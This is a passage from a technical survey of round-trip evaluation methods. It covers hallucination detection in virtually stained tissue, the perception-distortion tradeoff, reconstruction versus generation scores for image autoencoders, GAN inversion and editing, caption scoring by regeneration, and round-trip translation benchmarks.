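Recent work on virtual staining shows that invented and missing features can deceive specialists. Aydogan Ozcan's laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles, studied networks that make images of unstained tissue look as if the tissue had been treated with hematoxylin and eosin (H&E), the standard tissue stain. The input is an autofluorescence image, which records the faint light that unstained tissue gives off. *A robust and scalable framework for hallucination detection in virtual tissue staining* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a lung transplant patient whose chemically stained tissue contained many immune cells, a sign of acute rejection. One poorly trained network produced an image that looked well stained but lacked many of these cells' nuclei. A pathologist who had only that image might have concluded that the patient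 was not rejecting the transplant.

Three pathologists rated virtual stains of kidney tissue without seeing the chemically stained versions. They scored the nuclei, the cytoplasm and the space between cells from 1 to 4. Some images from poorly trained networks received acceptable scores even though nuclei were missing. Like the participants in the street-map test, the pathologists could judge whether an image was plausible but could not check it against the tissue.

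Researchers still use CycleGAN for this task. The preliminary study *Dual-Modal Autofluorescence Microscopy for CycleGAN-Based H&E-like Image Generation in Liver Tissue* (2026) reports that its images reproduced the colors and architecture of real stains and the approximate position of nuclei. Approximate positions may be enough to recognize the tissue type, but not to count cells.

*Attention-guided and MIL-constrained CycleGAN for high-fidelity virtual p16 and Ki-67 staining* (2026) covers two protein markers that help pathologists grade precancerous changes in the cervix. It adds constraints based on diagnostic features to CycleGAN and reports diagnostic performance consistent with real stains. Diagnostic performance is a more relevant test than realism, although two images can lead to the same grade and still mark different cells.

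### Repeated round trips as a fault detector

Ozcan's laboratory also uses round trips to find faulty images, and reports high accuracy. *Cycle Consistency-based Uncertainty Quantification of Neural Networks in Inverse Imaging Problems* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents the theory. In one example, a network g sharpens blurred photographs. The return map is a fixed mathematical model h of the blur, so it cannot learn a private code.

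Let y be the true sharp image and y₀ = y + ε the network's output, where ε is the unknown error. Blurring y₀ and sharpening it again gives y₁ = g(h(y₀)). The argument assumes that the network makes no error when it starts from the blurred version of the true image, so g(h(y)) = y. It also assumes that one cycle multiplies the distance between two similar images by at most L. The change over the first cycle is

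$$y_1 - y_0 = \big[g(h(y+\varepsilon)) - g(h(y))\big] - \varepsilon$$

The part in brackets is at most L times as large as ε, so if L is less than 1,

$$(1-L)\,\|\varepsilon\| \;\le\; \|y_1 - y_0\| \;\le\; (1+L)\,\|\varepsilon\|$$

With L = 0.5, an error of 10 units causes a change of 5 to 15 units. An observer can measure this change without knowing the true image.

The same inequality explains why the test fails for a system that has learned to make exact round trips. Suppose CycleGAN produces a wrong street map, restores the photograph perfectly from it, and translates the photograph again. It produces the same wrong map, so the change is zero however large the error. If the correct map also comes back unchanged, the distance between the two maps does not shrink, so L is at least 1 and the inequality no longer gives a useful lower bound on the change.

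A fixed return map does not remove this problem entirely. Suppose a blurred house number could be a 3 or an 8, and the network always outputs an 8. Blurring that output gives back the original blurred photograph, and repeating the cycle changes nothing, even if the true number is 3. The method can therefore miss invented details that the return map erases.

Huang and colleagues ran five cycles, fitted an exponential curve to the changes and used its parameters to predict the error. For blurred photographs with random Gaussian noise, the predictions explained 97% of the variation in the true error on the examples used for fitting. They still explained 81% for a type of noise that those examples did not include. A classifier based on the cycles was 85.0% accurate at identifying inputs with Gaussian noise, compared with 60.0% for a similar classifier that did not use the cycles.

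Their 2025 system for virtual stains, AQuA, replaces the blur model with a network that turns H&E images back into autofluorescence images. AQuA passes the stain being tested through this network, restains the result with a well-trained staining network, and repeats the process for five cycles. A classifier then uses the whole sequence of images to classify the original stain as acceptable or unacceptable. It was trained on examples from fully trained staining networks, labeled good, and from networks whose training had stopped early, labeled poor.

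AQuA classified about 2,100 kidney images with 99.8% accuracy and about 2,400 lung images with 97.8%. It also identified images from networks that had trained on too few examples, a kind of failure it had not been trained on. It performed better using the cycles than using only the original stain. After some adjustment, it detected faults such as blur and poor staining in chemically stained lung images from 49 outside sites with 87.6% accuracy.

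The design avoids several weaknesses of a cycle-consistency loss. The staining networks learned from paired images without a round-trip objective, so training did not reward them for hiding information that the return network could use. The return network learned from real H&E images to match autofluorescence images recorded from the same tissue. It is not completely independent of the staining network, because its training also rewarded outputs from which the fixed staining network could restore the H&E image. AQuA's classifier also learns which changes indicate a fault by training on labeled failures, whereas a cycle-consistency loss counts every close match as a success.

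AQuA only grades finished images, so the staining network does not adapt to it. Huang and colleagues suggest that AQuA could also help supervise the training of generative models. That might bring the problem back, because a staining network could then learn to produce images that AQuA accepts.

The accuracy figures are limited because the kidney test images came from three patients and the lung test images from one, and because the labels describe the network that made each image rather than the image itself. In a revised version of *Hallucination Detection in Virtually-Stained Histology*, Oh, Falahkheirkhah and colleagues (2024) object that well-trained networks also produce false features. AQuA may therefore be partly recognizing the typical output of an undertrained network. Consistent with this concern, pixel-based comparisons with the real stains could not separate the two groups of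 images, although such comparisons can also miss important errors.

Oh and colleagues define a hallucination by how far an image differs from its reference. Their test has a monitor rank the images by how trustworthy they seem, removes the least trusted ones, and measures the quality of the rest. With A as the average quality over all possible removal rates, the monitor's score is

$$\frac{A_{\text{monitor}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{perfect}} - A_{\text{random}}}$$

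A random ranking scores 0% and a perfect one 100%. The researchers applied the test to 140 staining models, including 40 CycleGANs that turned H&E images into stains for four breast cancer markers. For the CycleGANs, ranking the images by round-trip error scored an average of 3.3%, hardly better than chance. A version of round-trip error that compared the original and returned images by the discriminator's internal features scored −3.8%. Ranking by agreement among ten separately trained models scored 55%, and the researchers' own method, which detects unusual activity inside the generator, scored 64%.

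The references for these four tasks came from neighboring tissue slices, so they did not match the inputs exactly. This mismatch cannot explain the round trip's low score, because the other methods did well with the same references. Oh and colleagues suggest that monitors of this kind need careful tuning for each task. The round trip probably also scored low because it used CycleGAN's own return map, which was trained to restore the input from whatever the forward map produced. Oh and colleagues did not test AQuA itself, so it is unclear how much of its advantage comes from the separately trained return network, the labeled examples or the easier task of recognizing poorly trained models.

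The 2026 review *Optical digital twins for disease prevention, diagnosis, therapy, and intervention* recommends checking virtual stains for consistency with the raw optical measurements. This check could catch a virtual stain that omits a nucleus visible in the autofluorescence image, but not one that adds a feature that wouldn't appear in that image even if it were real.

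## Reconstruction scores for image compression, editing and captioning

Compressing and restoring an image is a round trip. So is finding the code from which an image generator reproduces a photograph, or captioning a photograph and regenerating it from the caption. Researchers have compared the reconstruction scores of such systems with other measures, such as how realistic the images are or which ones people choose. In several of these studies, systems with closer reconstructions did worse on the other measure.

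### Accuracy against realism

When a phone compresses a photograph, the user wants the restored photograph, so a reconstruction score measures the right image, which it doesn't do when the user wants a street map. But the closest reconstruction is not always the best-looking one. Blau and Michaeli (2017) proved in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* that accuracy and realism conflict when the available data do not fully determine the original image.

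They call the average difference between an original X and its restored version X̂ the *distortion*. They measure realism by comparing the distribution of restored images with the distribution of real ones:

$$\text{distortion} = \mathbb{E}[\Delta(X,\hat{X})], \qquad \text{lack of realism} = d(p_X, p_{\hat{X}})$$

Here Δ is any measure of the difference between two images, and d is a divergence between two distributions.

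Suppose that a pixel is equally likely to be 0 (black) or 1 (white), given the compressed data. A decoder that always outputs 0.5 is off by 0.5 every time, so its average squared error is 0.25, the lowest possible. But if real images contain only black and white pixels, an observer can tell that the gray ones aren't real. A decoder that picks 0 or 1 at random produces pixels that look real, but half of them are off by 1, so its average squared error is 0.5. A third decoder could output gray half the time and pick 0 or 1 at random the other half. The last column shows how often an ideal observer could tell a restored pixel from a real one, where 50% is guessing.

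| Decoder | Squared error | Observer's success |
|---|---|---|
| Always gray | 0.25 | 100% |
| Gray half the time | 0.375 | 75% |
| Random black or white | 0.5 | 50% |

No decoder can do better in this example, because every black or white output has an average squared error of 0.5 and every other value is recognizably fake. More generally, Blau and Michaeli proved that perfect realism never requires more than twice the lowest possible squared error, which is a loss of about 3 dB in PSNR. A decoder can stay within this limit by choosing at random among the possible originals in proportion to their probability.

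Blau and Michaeli proved that some tradeoff between distortion and realism exists for every distortion measure, not only for squared error, which rewards averaging. The tradeoff tends to be milder for measures that compare content rather than pixels. One measure they tested counts an image as wrong unless it matches the original exactly, so the best strategy is to output the single most probable original. They applied this strategy to noisy images from a collection in which one image in eleven was blank and the others were handwritten digits. As the noise increased, the strategy returned more blanks, presumably because the blank image was far more common than any particular drawing of a digit.

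They also compared 16 algorithms that enlarge photographs fourfold, using six distortion measures and a separate measure of realism. No algorithm was both very accurate and very realistic. Among the algorithms closest to the theoretical limit, the more accurate ones looked less real, but farther from it, accuracy and realism could improve together. A reconstruction score can therefore be a good guide to quality among weak systems but misleading among strong ones.

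Realism alone is not enough either. A decoder that ignored its input and returned a random real photograph would have perfect realism. The decoder that picks black or white pixels at random is also wrong half the time, which would be unacceptable if the pixels showed a tumor. Blau and Michaeli therefore recommend reporting both a measure of realism and a measure of distortion.

*An Introduction to Neural Data Compression* (2022) applies the result to lossy compression, which discards some information to save space. If a codec (a compression program and its decoder) minimizes average distortion, its restored images will not have the same distribution as the originals. A larger file preserves more information, which can reduce the conflict between low distortion and matching the distribution. *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (2026) describes how later theory added file size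 to the analysis. Claude Shannon's classical theory gives the lowest possible distortion for a given number of bits, and the extended version also limits how much the distribution of restored images may differ from that of real ones.

### Better reconstruction, worse generation

Many image generators use compression internally. In *latent diffusion*, an autoencoder first learns to compress images. Its encoder turns an image into a smaller grid of numbers, called a latent, and its decoder turns the latent back into an image. A diffusion or flow-matching model then learns to produce new latents from random noise, and the same decoder turns them into images.

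FID has two versions, one for each use of the decoder. *Reconstruction FID* (rFID) compares real images with their reconstructions, while *generation FID* (gFID) compares them with newly generated images. Only rFID is a round-trip score. Developers have often used it to choose an autoencoder, assuming that a decoder that restores photographs well will also produce good new images.

Yao, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Reconstruction vs. Generation*, tested this assumption with autoencoders that turned each 256-by-256-pixel image into a 16-by-16 grid. They varied the number of channels (values stored at each grid position) from 16 to 64, so the latent contained 4,096 to 16,384 values. They then trained generators for 80 epochs on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs.

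They also trained versions of the autoencoders with an *alignment loss*, which rewards latents for resembling the features of DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels to represent image content. The loss compares latents with features at each position, and also compares their patterns of similarity between positions. The table shows both versions; lower FID and higher PSNR are better.

| Channels | Alignment | PSNR (dB) | rFID | gFID, smaller generator | gFID, larger generator |
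|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | No | 24.76 | 0.43 | 21.20 | 8.80 |
| 32 | No | 26.75 | 0.24 | 31.90 | 11.20 |
| 64 | No | 28.57 | 0.18 | 45.81 | 16.51 |
| 16 | Yes | 24.27 | 0.56 | 19.25 | 8.49 |
| 32 | Yes | 25.81 | 0.33 | 19.93 | 8.40 |
| 64 | Yes | 28.34 | 0.23 | 29.86 | 13.24 |

Without alignment, going from 16 to 64 channels cut rFID by more than half and more than doubled the smaller generator's gFID. More channels preserve more detail, but the generator must learn a larger and less orderly set of numbers. Every generator trained for the same number of epochs, so the results don't show how well each could do with more training. Larger generators narrowed the gap between the 16-channel and 32-channel results, but it was still noticeable at 1.6 billion parameters.

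Alignment made reconstruction slightly worse and generation better in every comparison. With 32 channels, it removed almost all of the disadvantage. With 64 channels, the aligned autoencoder still led to worse images than the ordinary one with 16. *Diffusable Latents from Structure-Agnostic Distillation* (2026) reproduced the aligned system's main result with the same training budget, reaching a gFID of 2.12 against the original 2.11.

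### Which scores predict generation

Yao and colleagues varied one family of autoencoders. Xu, He and colleagues compared 13 publicly available ones in *Making Reconstruction FID Predictive of Diffusion Generation FID* (2026), including those of the image generators Stable Diffusion and FLUX. They trained generators of two sizes on the latents and calculated rank correlations between the autoencoders' scores and the resulting gFID. A rank correlation is 1 if two rankings agree completely and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

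The rank correlation between rFID and gFID ranged from −0.31 to −0.21. With so few autoencoders, this is indistinguishable from no relationship. Scores that compare each image with its own reconstruction did worse. Autoencoders that ranked higher on PSNR tended to rank lower on generation, with a correlation of about −0.8, and LPIPS gave a similar result.

Xu and colleagues explain the reversal with an autoencoder that has only two training images and adds some noise to each latent. To reconstruct both images reliably, the autoencoder should place their latents far apart, so that the noise never makes the decoder output the wrong image. But a diffusion model often produces new samples by mixing features of its training examples, so its latents can land in the gap, where the decoder has not been trained. If the two images' latents overlap, the decoder sometimes outputs the wrong image, but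 a latent between them is more likely to produce something valid.

They turned this explanation into a test, *interpolated FID*. For each image's latent z, they find a near neighbor z′ among the latents of other images and decode a point halfway between them. In its simplest form the halfway point is

$$\hat{z} = \frac{z + z'}{2}$$

They then calculate the FID between the decoded images and the real ones. For the larger generator, the rank correlation with gFID was 0.91. It fell to 0.53 when they moved only a fifth of the way toward the neighbor, and to −0.21 when they didn't move at all, which is ordinary rFID. The researchers compared different versions of the test on the same 13 autoencoders, so 0.91 may be somewhat too high, although the simple average above still reached 0.78.

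The autoencoders also differ in architecture, latent size and training. Five learned only to reconstruct, while most of the others had additional objectives intended to help generation. Because of these differences, the negative correlation with PSNR doesn't prove that better reconstruction causes worse generation, but PSNR would still have been a poor way to choose among these autoencoders.

*A Latent Distribution Perspective on Evaluating and Improving Latent Generative Models* (Fang, Shu and colleagues, 2026) offers a related explanation and tests it more directly. In a round trip, the decoder receives latents from the encoder, but during generation it receives latents from the generator, which have a somewhat different distribution. The decoder can amplify this difference. A simple classifier could distinguish the two kinds of latent almost perfectly using the decoder's internal features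 from one of its early stages.

Under simplifying assumptions, including that both sets of latents are Gaussian, they derive a limit on gFID:

$$\sqrt{\text{gFID}} \le \sqrt{\text{rFID}} + \kappa\sqrt{d(P_e, P_g)}$$

Here d(P_e, P_g) is the distance between the distributions of encoder latents and generated latents, and κ describes how much the decoder and the network used for FID can amplify differences. In the figures from Yao and colleagues for 16 channels and the smaller generator, the square root of gFID is about 4.6 and the square root of rFID is about 0.7, so if the inequality holds, the mismatch term must be at least 3.9. Cutting rFID from 0.43 to 0.18 lowers its square root by only about 0.2, and a small increase in the mismatch would cancel that gain.

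Fang and colleagues evaluate the decoder between reconstruction and generation by adding noise to an encoder's latent, letting the generator remove it, and decoding the result. With no noise this is ordinary reconstruction, and with noise alone it is ordinary generation. Their study used largely the same autoencoders as Xu and colleagues. For the larger generator, the rank correlation between the resulting FID and gFID was 0.84 at a noise level of 0.6 and 0.99 at 0.8, compared with −0.34 for rFID. Much of this improvement follows from the score's definition, because the score becomes gFID as the noise level approaches 1. The score also requires a trained generator, so unlike interpolated FID, it can't help a developer choose an autoencoder before training the generator.

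Their last experiment is stronger evidence because it kept the encoder and generator fixed. They trained only the decoder further, to restore original photographs from partly generated latents. The gFID improved from 16.58 to 12.21 for the smallest generator and from 9.78 to 7.47 for the largest, but ordinary reconstruction became less accurate. A developer who judged the new decoder by its reconstructions would therefore have rejected it.

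Other work from 2026 attributes the problem to small errors in the generated latents. Li, Zhou and colleagues argue in *Taming Sampling Perturbations with Variance Expansion Loss for Latent Diffusion Models* that common autoencoders produce overly compact sets of latents, and that tolerance to sampling errors helps determine image quality. *Rethinking the Reconstruction-Generation Gap in Representation Autoencoders* (2026) adds that a diffusion model makes errors of similar size in every direction, while a decoder may tolerate a large error in one direction and only a tiny one in another. In that study, using several layers of a vision model as the latent made reconstructions much sharper but made generated images worse.

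Better reconstruction also did not lead to better generation in *WithinVAE* (2026), which reports a gFID of 9.12 for its autoencoder and 2.25 for a competing one, RPiAE (lower is better). However, its generated images covered the variety of real ones slightly better than RPiAE's did. The paper suggests that the higher gFID may come from a poor fit between the scale of the latents and the generator.

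*Same Tokenizer, Better Tokens* (2026) points out that pairing images with their own reconstructions affects the bias that comes from using a limited number of images, which is a reason not to compare rFID and gFID values directly. A perfect reconstruction has an rFID of exactly zero because the two sets of images are identical, but a perfect generator would still have a gFID above zero because its images would be a different random sample from the same distribution.

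Automatic tests of generated images can fail to reflect visual quality too. In *Visual Generation Tuning* (2025), the version with the best reconstructions did worse on two such tests, GenEval and DPG-Bench, and relaxing its reconstruction objective raised those scores. Yet the version with the best reconstructions produced finer textures and sharper lighting than a version that scored higher on both tests.

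### Codes that reproduce a photograph but resist editing

Some image editors work by changing the code from which a generator draws an image. To edit a real photograph x, the editor first needs a code that reproduces it. Finding one is called *inversion*:

$$w^* = \arg\min_w \Delta(g(w), x)$$

Here g is the generator and w is the code. The editor then changes w\*, for example by adding a direction that makes faces look older, and generates a new image. The unedited reconstruction is of little use because at best it reproduces the photograph the user already has.

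Abdal, Qin and Wonka (2019), in *Image2StyleGAN*, showed that an image generator can reproduce kinds of images it was never trained on. They used a StyleGAN generator trained only on human faces. StyleGAN normally uses one code, a list of 512 numbers, for all 18 of its layers. Abdal and colleagues gave each layer its own list, enlarging the code to 9,216 numbers, and adjusted these numbers to make the output match a chosen image. The generator reproduced cats, dogs, paintings and cars reasonably well.

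The codes for these images were not useful for much else. Abdal and colleagues tested morphing, which gradually changes the code of one image into that of another. Morphing worked well between faces but failed for other images, where contours of human faces appeared halfway between images of different kinds. They suggest that the early layers still produced something like a face, which the later layers then covered. When they removed the nose from a portrait, the code reproduced a face without a nose, so the larger code space was not limited to complete faces.

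Searching for the code resembles Chu and colleagues' attack on CycleGAN, in which almost any street map could encode a chosen photograph. In both cases, an optimizer with enough numbers to adjust can make a network output an image that its usual inputs would not produce. The morphing test resembles interpolated FID, which also decodes a point halfway between two codes.

In *Designing an Encoder for StyleGAN Image Manipulation*, Tov, Alaluf and colleagues (2021) measured how training for close reconstruction can harm editing. They trained two encoders to find StyleGAN codes for images. The first was trained only to reconstruct images closely. The second was also trained to keep the lists of numbers for different layers similar to one another and close to those used in StyleGAN's own training. The second encoder reconstructed images less closely, but its codes stayed in a region where StyleGAN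 works well.

The researchers showed 87 people pairs of reconstructions and pairs of edited images, and asked which image in each pair looked more realistic. The table compares their choices with the encoders' scores (lower is better for both LPIPS and FID).

| | Faces | Cars | Horses |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS of reconstruction, close encoder | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| LPIPS of reconstruction, editing encoder | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
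| Preferred editing encoder's reconstructions | 56.3% | 74.3% | 93.5% |
| Preferred editing encoder's edits | 85.7% | 81.7% | 86.5% |
| FID of edits, close encoder | 62.5 | 12.9 | 40.5 |
| FID of edits, editing encoder | 81.1 | 15.4 | 35.3 |

For horses, the more accurate reconstructions preserved details such as a saddle but distorted the head, and people strongly preferred the less accurate ones. For cars, the two encoders had the same LPIPS, but people preferred the second encoder's edits by a wide margin. Participants judged only realism, so the results don't show which encoder better preserved a person's identity or made the requested change.

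FID disagreed with the participants on edited faces and cars. Tov and colleagues note that FID also reacts to changes in content. If a system reproduced every face perfectly but gave all the men realistic beards, each image would look real, but FID would rise because the collection had changed. This is a particular problem for edited images, which should differ from the originals. It matters less for the gFID comparisons of autoencoders, where the generated images should match the real collection. However, those comparisons lack direct evidence from human judgments.

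Tov and colleagues also propose a round trip that includes an edit. It encodes a photograph, edits the code, generates the edited image, encodes that image and reverses the edit. The final code should equal the first. An encoder that gives every photograph the same code would fail this test, because reversing the edit would move the final code away from the first.

The balance between reconstruction and editing also depends on how long the search for a code runs. *Cycle Encoding of a StyleGAN Encoder for Improved Reconstruction and Editability* (2022) found that more optimization steps on a single photograph made the reconstruction closer but the code harder to edit, possibly because the code overfitted the photograph.

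Diffusion and flow-matching models can also be inverted, by running the generating process backward to find the noise that would produce a photograph. Because the process is nearly reversible, a close reconstruction is expected and is weak evidence of how the image will respond to an edit. In a 2026 experiment, Tewel and colleagues found the same kind of tradeoff, though they trained an editor directly and did not test inversion. Removing the cycle-consistency loss improved the edits but made the editor preserve less of the source.

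The autoencoders inside current generators can also fail a version of the morphing test. Xu and colleagues found that in the latent spaces of Stable Diffusion and FLUX, an image's nearest neighbor often shows something unrelated, and the point halfway between the two decodes to an invalid image. In autoencoders designed with generation in mind, neighbors were more closely related and the halfway images were realistic. The researchers used this result to explain generation quality, so its value for predicting edits is less certain.

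### Scoring a caption by drawing it again

A round-trip score for a caption compares the original photograph with an image that an image generator draws from the caption. Many photographs fit the same caption. *Learning How To Ask* (2024) observes that generated captions always contain less detail than the image, while image generators add details that the text leaves open. Given a correct caption for a photograph of a red car, the generator might draw a car of a different make, facing the other way. The absolute score is therefore hard to interpret, and comparing two captions of the same photograph is more useful.

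In *Cycle Consistency as Reward*, Bahng, Chan and colleagues (2025) used the score to rank captions. Several captioning models described the same photograph, an image generator drew each description, and captions ranked higher when their images were more similar to the photograph. They also ranked generated images by how well a caption of each one matched the original prompt. They built a dataset of 866,000 comparisons and trained a model called CycleReward to predict which caption or image ranked higher.

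For detailed captions, CycleReward outperformed the leading measures of image-text agreement. Existing measures often learn from preferences collected from people or other AI systems, so this result is good evidence that round trips can replace some of those judgments. Training other models on the comparisons used to train CycleReward also improved their results on a wide range of image-and-language tasks.

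The raw round-trip score was less accurate than the model trained on it. Because an image generator gives a different image for each random seed, Bahng and colleagues averaged the error over several images:

$$\text{error}(c) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\|x - F(c, z_n)\|$$

where x is the original photograph, c is the caption, F is the image generator and z_n is the random noise for the n-th image. Using more images generally helped, but the improvement leveled off at about five and never reached the performance of CycleReward. Random variation therefore explains only part of the raw score's weakness. A likely reason for the rest is that the generator makes some mistakes with every seed, such as drawing the wrong number of objects. A model trained on many different photographs may learn what usually makes a caption better and be less affected by such mistakes in any one case.

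The experiment also avoids some of the conditions that encourage shortcuts. The captioning models were already trained, and they had not been trained together with the image generator, so they could not have developed a private code with it. Training a captioner directly on the score, as *CycleCap* does, is more likely to produce wording that suits the generator rather than the reader.

### Caption faults that survive the round trip

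The score can reveal a caption that leads the generator to draw something visibly different. It doesn't reveal faults that leave the new image unaffected, such as the invented holiday in the earlier example of a beach photograph, or omissions that the generator fills in. If a caption says "a kitchen" and leaves out the refrigerator, the generator may draw one anyway, and the caption is scored as if it had mentioned it. The score is also a poor measure of writing quality, because a disordered list of keywords might produce as good an image as a clear sentence.

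Errors can also cancel if a system confuses the same two concepts in both directions. *Saying the Unsaid* (2025) found that models sometimes replace what an image or text contains with a concept they associate with it. In one example a system described a cow as a pig, and in another it drew a balloon instead of a cherry. A system could call a cow a pig and then draw a cow from the word "pig". Using a captioner and an image generator from different developers makes this less likely, but models trained on similar data may still share such associations.

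Round-trip scores can also miss captioning errors when the image is famous. *Modal Aphasia* reports that leading models can reproduce well-known film artwork almost perfectly but get crucial details wrong when they describe it. A caption that names the film and then describes the poster incorrectly might still score well, because the generator could draw the poster from memory and ignore the description.

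Repeating a round trip can reveal errors that a single one hides. *The Telephone Game* (Mollah, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) studies how meaning drifts when a single model alternately describes images and draws them. *Saying the Unsaid* uses the same procedure to amplify a model's substitutions until they are easy to see.

Repetition can also make the pictures more alike. *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them, AIs veer towards the generic*, published by Scimex, reports on an experiment with Stable Diffusion XL, which generates images, and LLaVA, which describes them. Starting from 100 varied prompts, the pairs of models moved toward generic pictures. One prompt described a person alone in nature who finds an old book with exactly eight pages, written in a forgotten language. A generic picture is easy to describe and draw again, so later round trips could score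 well even after the picture has lost most of what the prompt asked for. Comparing each result with the first prompt, as well as the previous picture, would reveal the loss.

However, a loop can drift even when no caption is wrong. In *Learning How To Ask*, a loop that began with the text "a happy day" moved from a wedding photo shoot to an ordinary walk in a garden, and every image still fit the original words. Loops that began with an image stayed much closer to their starting point, even over 20 cycles. A long loop therefore measures the vagueness of the starting text as well as the models' mistakes.

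A poor result also doesn't show whether the caption or the image generator caused it. The Image Reconstruction Game (Hakimov, 2026) addresses this by keeping one component fixed while varying the other. A describing model gives instructions to an image generator, receives the picture and can add corrections until it rates the match as good enough. If two describing models use the same generator, a consistent difference between their final images is more likely to come from the descriptions. The study also relates the course of these exchanges to human judgments of the images, which can show when the describing model stops too early.

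## Round-trip scores for translated text, code and edited documents

Researchers also use round trips to grade finished models that translate text, write code or edit documents. Hidden signals are unlikely in such models, but copied words and canceling errors can still raise the scores, so the scores need checking against other evidence, ideally human judgment. For translation, that evidence has become more favorable to round-trip scores since 2005. Both the translation systems and the methods for comparing the original and returned texts have changed in that time.

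### Word-for-word translation in 2005

Somers tested whether round trips could help people choose among free online translation systems. The test used four texts of about 100 sentences each, two from French tourist websites and two from European Parliament proceedings. Five systems translated each text and then translated the result back.

Somers used two automatic measures to compare the first translation with a human translation and the round trip with the original text. BLEU counts how many short word sequences in a text also appear in the reference text, and the F-score combines the shares of matching words in the two texts. If round trips were a good guide to translation quality, the translation and round-trip scores would rise and fall together. Over the 20 pairs of scores, the correlation was −0.04 with BLEU, which means no relationship, and 0.61 with the F-score, which Somers considered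 far too low to be useful. For two of the four texts, the system with the best translation came fourth or fifth on the round trip.

In a second experiment, Somers tested whether round trips can show which texts are easy to translate. One system translated three texts from the first experiment and three easier ones: the story of Goldilocks, Canadian weather forecasts and phrases for tourists. The translations of the easier texts had higher BLEU scores, but all six round trips scored about the same.

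Somers attributes this to a form of copying. When the systems of the time could not analyze a sentence, they translated it word by word. Translating each word back tends to restore the original, even if the intermediate translation makes no sense. One system turned "tit for tat" into the meaningless Portuguese *melharuco para o tat* and then restored the English phrase exactly.

Scoring by word matching made the problem worse. A sentence about a Russian court case came back as a jumble beginning "Everyone of which here delighted become us", but it still got a fairly high BLEU score of 0.59 because it kept about two thirds of the original words.

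A good translation can also produce a poor round trip. The sentence "Select this link to look at our home page" became acceptable Italian, with one possible gender error. The translation back into English introduced nearly all of the errors, producing "Selections this connection in order to watch our Home Page".

Somers acknowledged that human ratings might have given a different result. The experiments show that matching words after a round trip is a poor predictor of how closely a translation matches a human one. They don't show whether a careful reader of the returned text could predict this better.

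### Human ratings and newer systems

Van Zaanen and Zwarts reached a similarly negative conclusion in 2006, even when they combined several translation systems to reduce the effect of any one system's errors. *Revisiting Round-Trip Translation for Quality Estimation* (2020) cites a more encouraging experiment from 2010, in which people's ratings of translations correlated significantly with their ratings of the corresponding round trips. The paper also criticizes BLEU for penalizing a returned sentence that uses different words, even when the meaning is the same. BLEU can also score jumbled text too highly.

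Copying was a particular problem in statistical systems, which assembled translations from matching words and phrases before neural networks replaced them. When Zhuo, Xu and colleagues (2023) controlled for copying in *Rethinking Round-Trip Translation for Machine Translation Evaluation*, round-trip scores correlated with translation quality. The scores also improved quality estimates for individual sentences, according to the summary by Kopanov and Atanasova (2026) in *Distinguishing Lexical Deviation from Semantic Resilience in LLM-Based Round-Trip Translation*.

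The same summary includes a less favorable result from Crone, Power and Weldon (2021), who measured how much a sentence's meaning changed during a round trip and compared this with human judgments of the translation. The correlation was weak for English-German translation and moderate for English-Chinese. One possible reason is that machines translate better between English and German, which leaves less variation in quality for a score to detect.

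### A correlation of 0.94 from six model variants

Skorobogat and colleagues report much closer agreement for current language models. They found a rank correlation of 0.94 between round-trip scores and ratings from LMArena, a website where people ask questions and choose between different models' answers.

The figure comes from only six model variants. The researchers tested three open models (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Qwen3-235B), each with and without extended reasoning. Each variant translated English texts into another language and directly back. The seven languages included Chinese, German and Spanish. With n variants and d for the difference between a variant's two ranks, the rank correlation is

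$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{6 \times 35} \approx 0.94$$

The sum of 2 means that the two rankings are identical except for one swapped pair of neighbors. Six variants can be ranked in 720 ways, and only six agree this well or better, so chance alone would produce such a result less than 1% of the time. But two variants of the same model are likely to have similar abilities, so the six results are not fully independent.

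Skorobogat and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is small and contrast the correlation with those of other benchmarks. Across the same six variants, scores on a multilingual mathematics test correlated with the LMArena ratings at −0.09, and scores on a test of regional knowledge at −0.26. The researchers also chose models of similar strength, so the result does not simply reflect large models beating small ones.

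LMArena ratings measure more than translation, since a user may prefer an answer in any language because it is more accurate or better organized. The correlation is therefore evidence that round-trip scores can predict which model people prefer in widely spoken languages, but it doesn't show how often a translation is correct when its round trip is good.

The benchmark, *Lost in Translation*, is harder than the test used to measure the correlation. It has 200 English texts, including scientific abstracts, slang and passages that depend on implied meaning. Models translate each text through eight chains of four languages and back into English, which gives 1,600 samples. One chain runs through Portuguese, Quechua, Spanish and Guarani.

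A language model compares each returned text with the original and deducts 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one. A text needs at least 80 points to pass. If every text starts with 100 points, a single critical error fails it, while a text with four major errors can still pass.

The best model, Gemini-3-Flash, passed on 97.0% of texts for chains of languages with plentiful training data, and on 59.2% for the two chains that included languages with little training data. The next-best model on those two chains passed on only 32.0%. Skorobogat and colleagues acknowledge that a chain doesn't show which of its languages caused a failure. Their correlation with user ratings covers only widely spoken languages, so it is weak evidence about languages with little training data.

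Burkert and colleagues, whose benchmark uses one language at a time, validated their panel of language-model judges against professional annotators. They also tested grammar, using difficult sentences written by linguists in each language. Models that translated competently were often near chance at finding the errors. The best model reached a Matthews correlation coefficient of 0.36, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Recognizing an error is a different skill from avoiding one, but the result is a reason not to treat a good round trip as proof of good grammar, since an ungrammatical Finnish sentence with a clear meaning can come back as perfect English.

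### Retesting the copying objection

Skorobogat and colleagues argue that the old statistical systems had a copying flaw that neural ones do not share. To see whether the classic problems still distort the scores, they wrote 60 more test sentences with idioms, ambiguous words, sudden changes of tone and confusing grammar. The models translated each one through the same eight chains, producing 480 samples.

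The average pass rate was 41.3%, compared with 52.6% on the main benchmark, but the ranking of the models hardly changed (rank correlation 0.95).

This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because both scores come from round trips. A model that translated idioms literally and then restored them would have an advantage on both. Grading the intermediate translations would show whether the scores reflect translation quality, but the robustness test doesn't grade them.

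Idioms were the hardest of the five categories, with an average pass rate of 35.3%, which suggests that models could not easily restore them by translating word for word. However, a literal translation has more opportunities to go wrong in a chain of four languages than in the single round trip in Somers's example.

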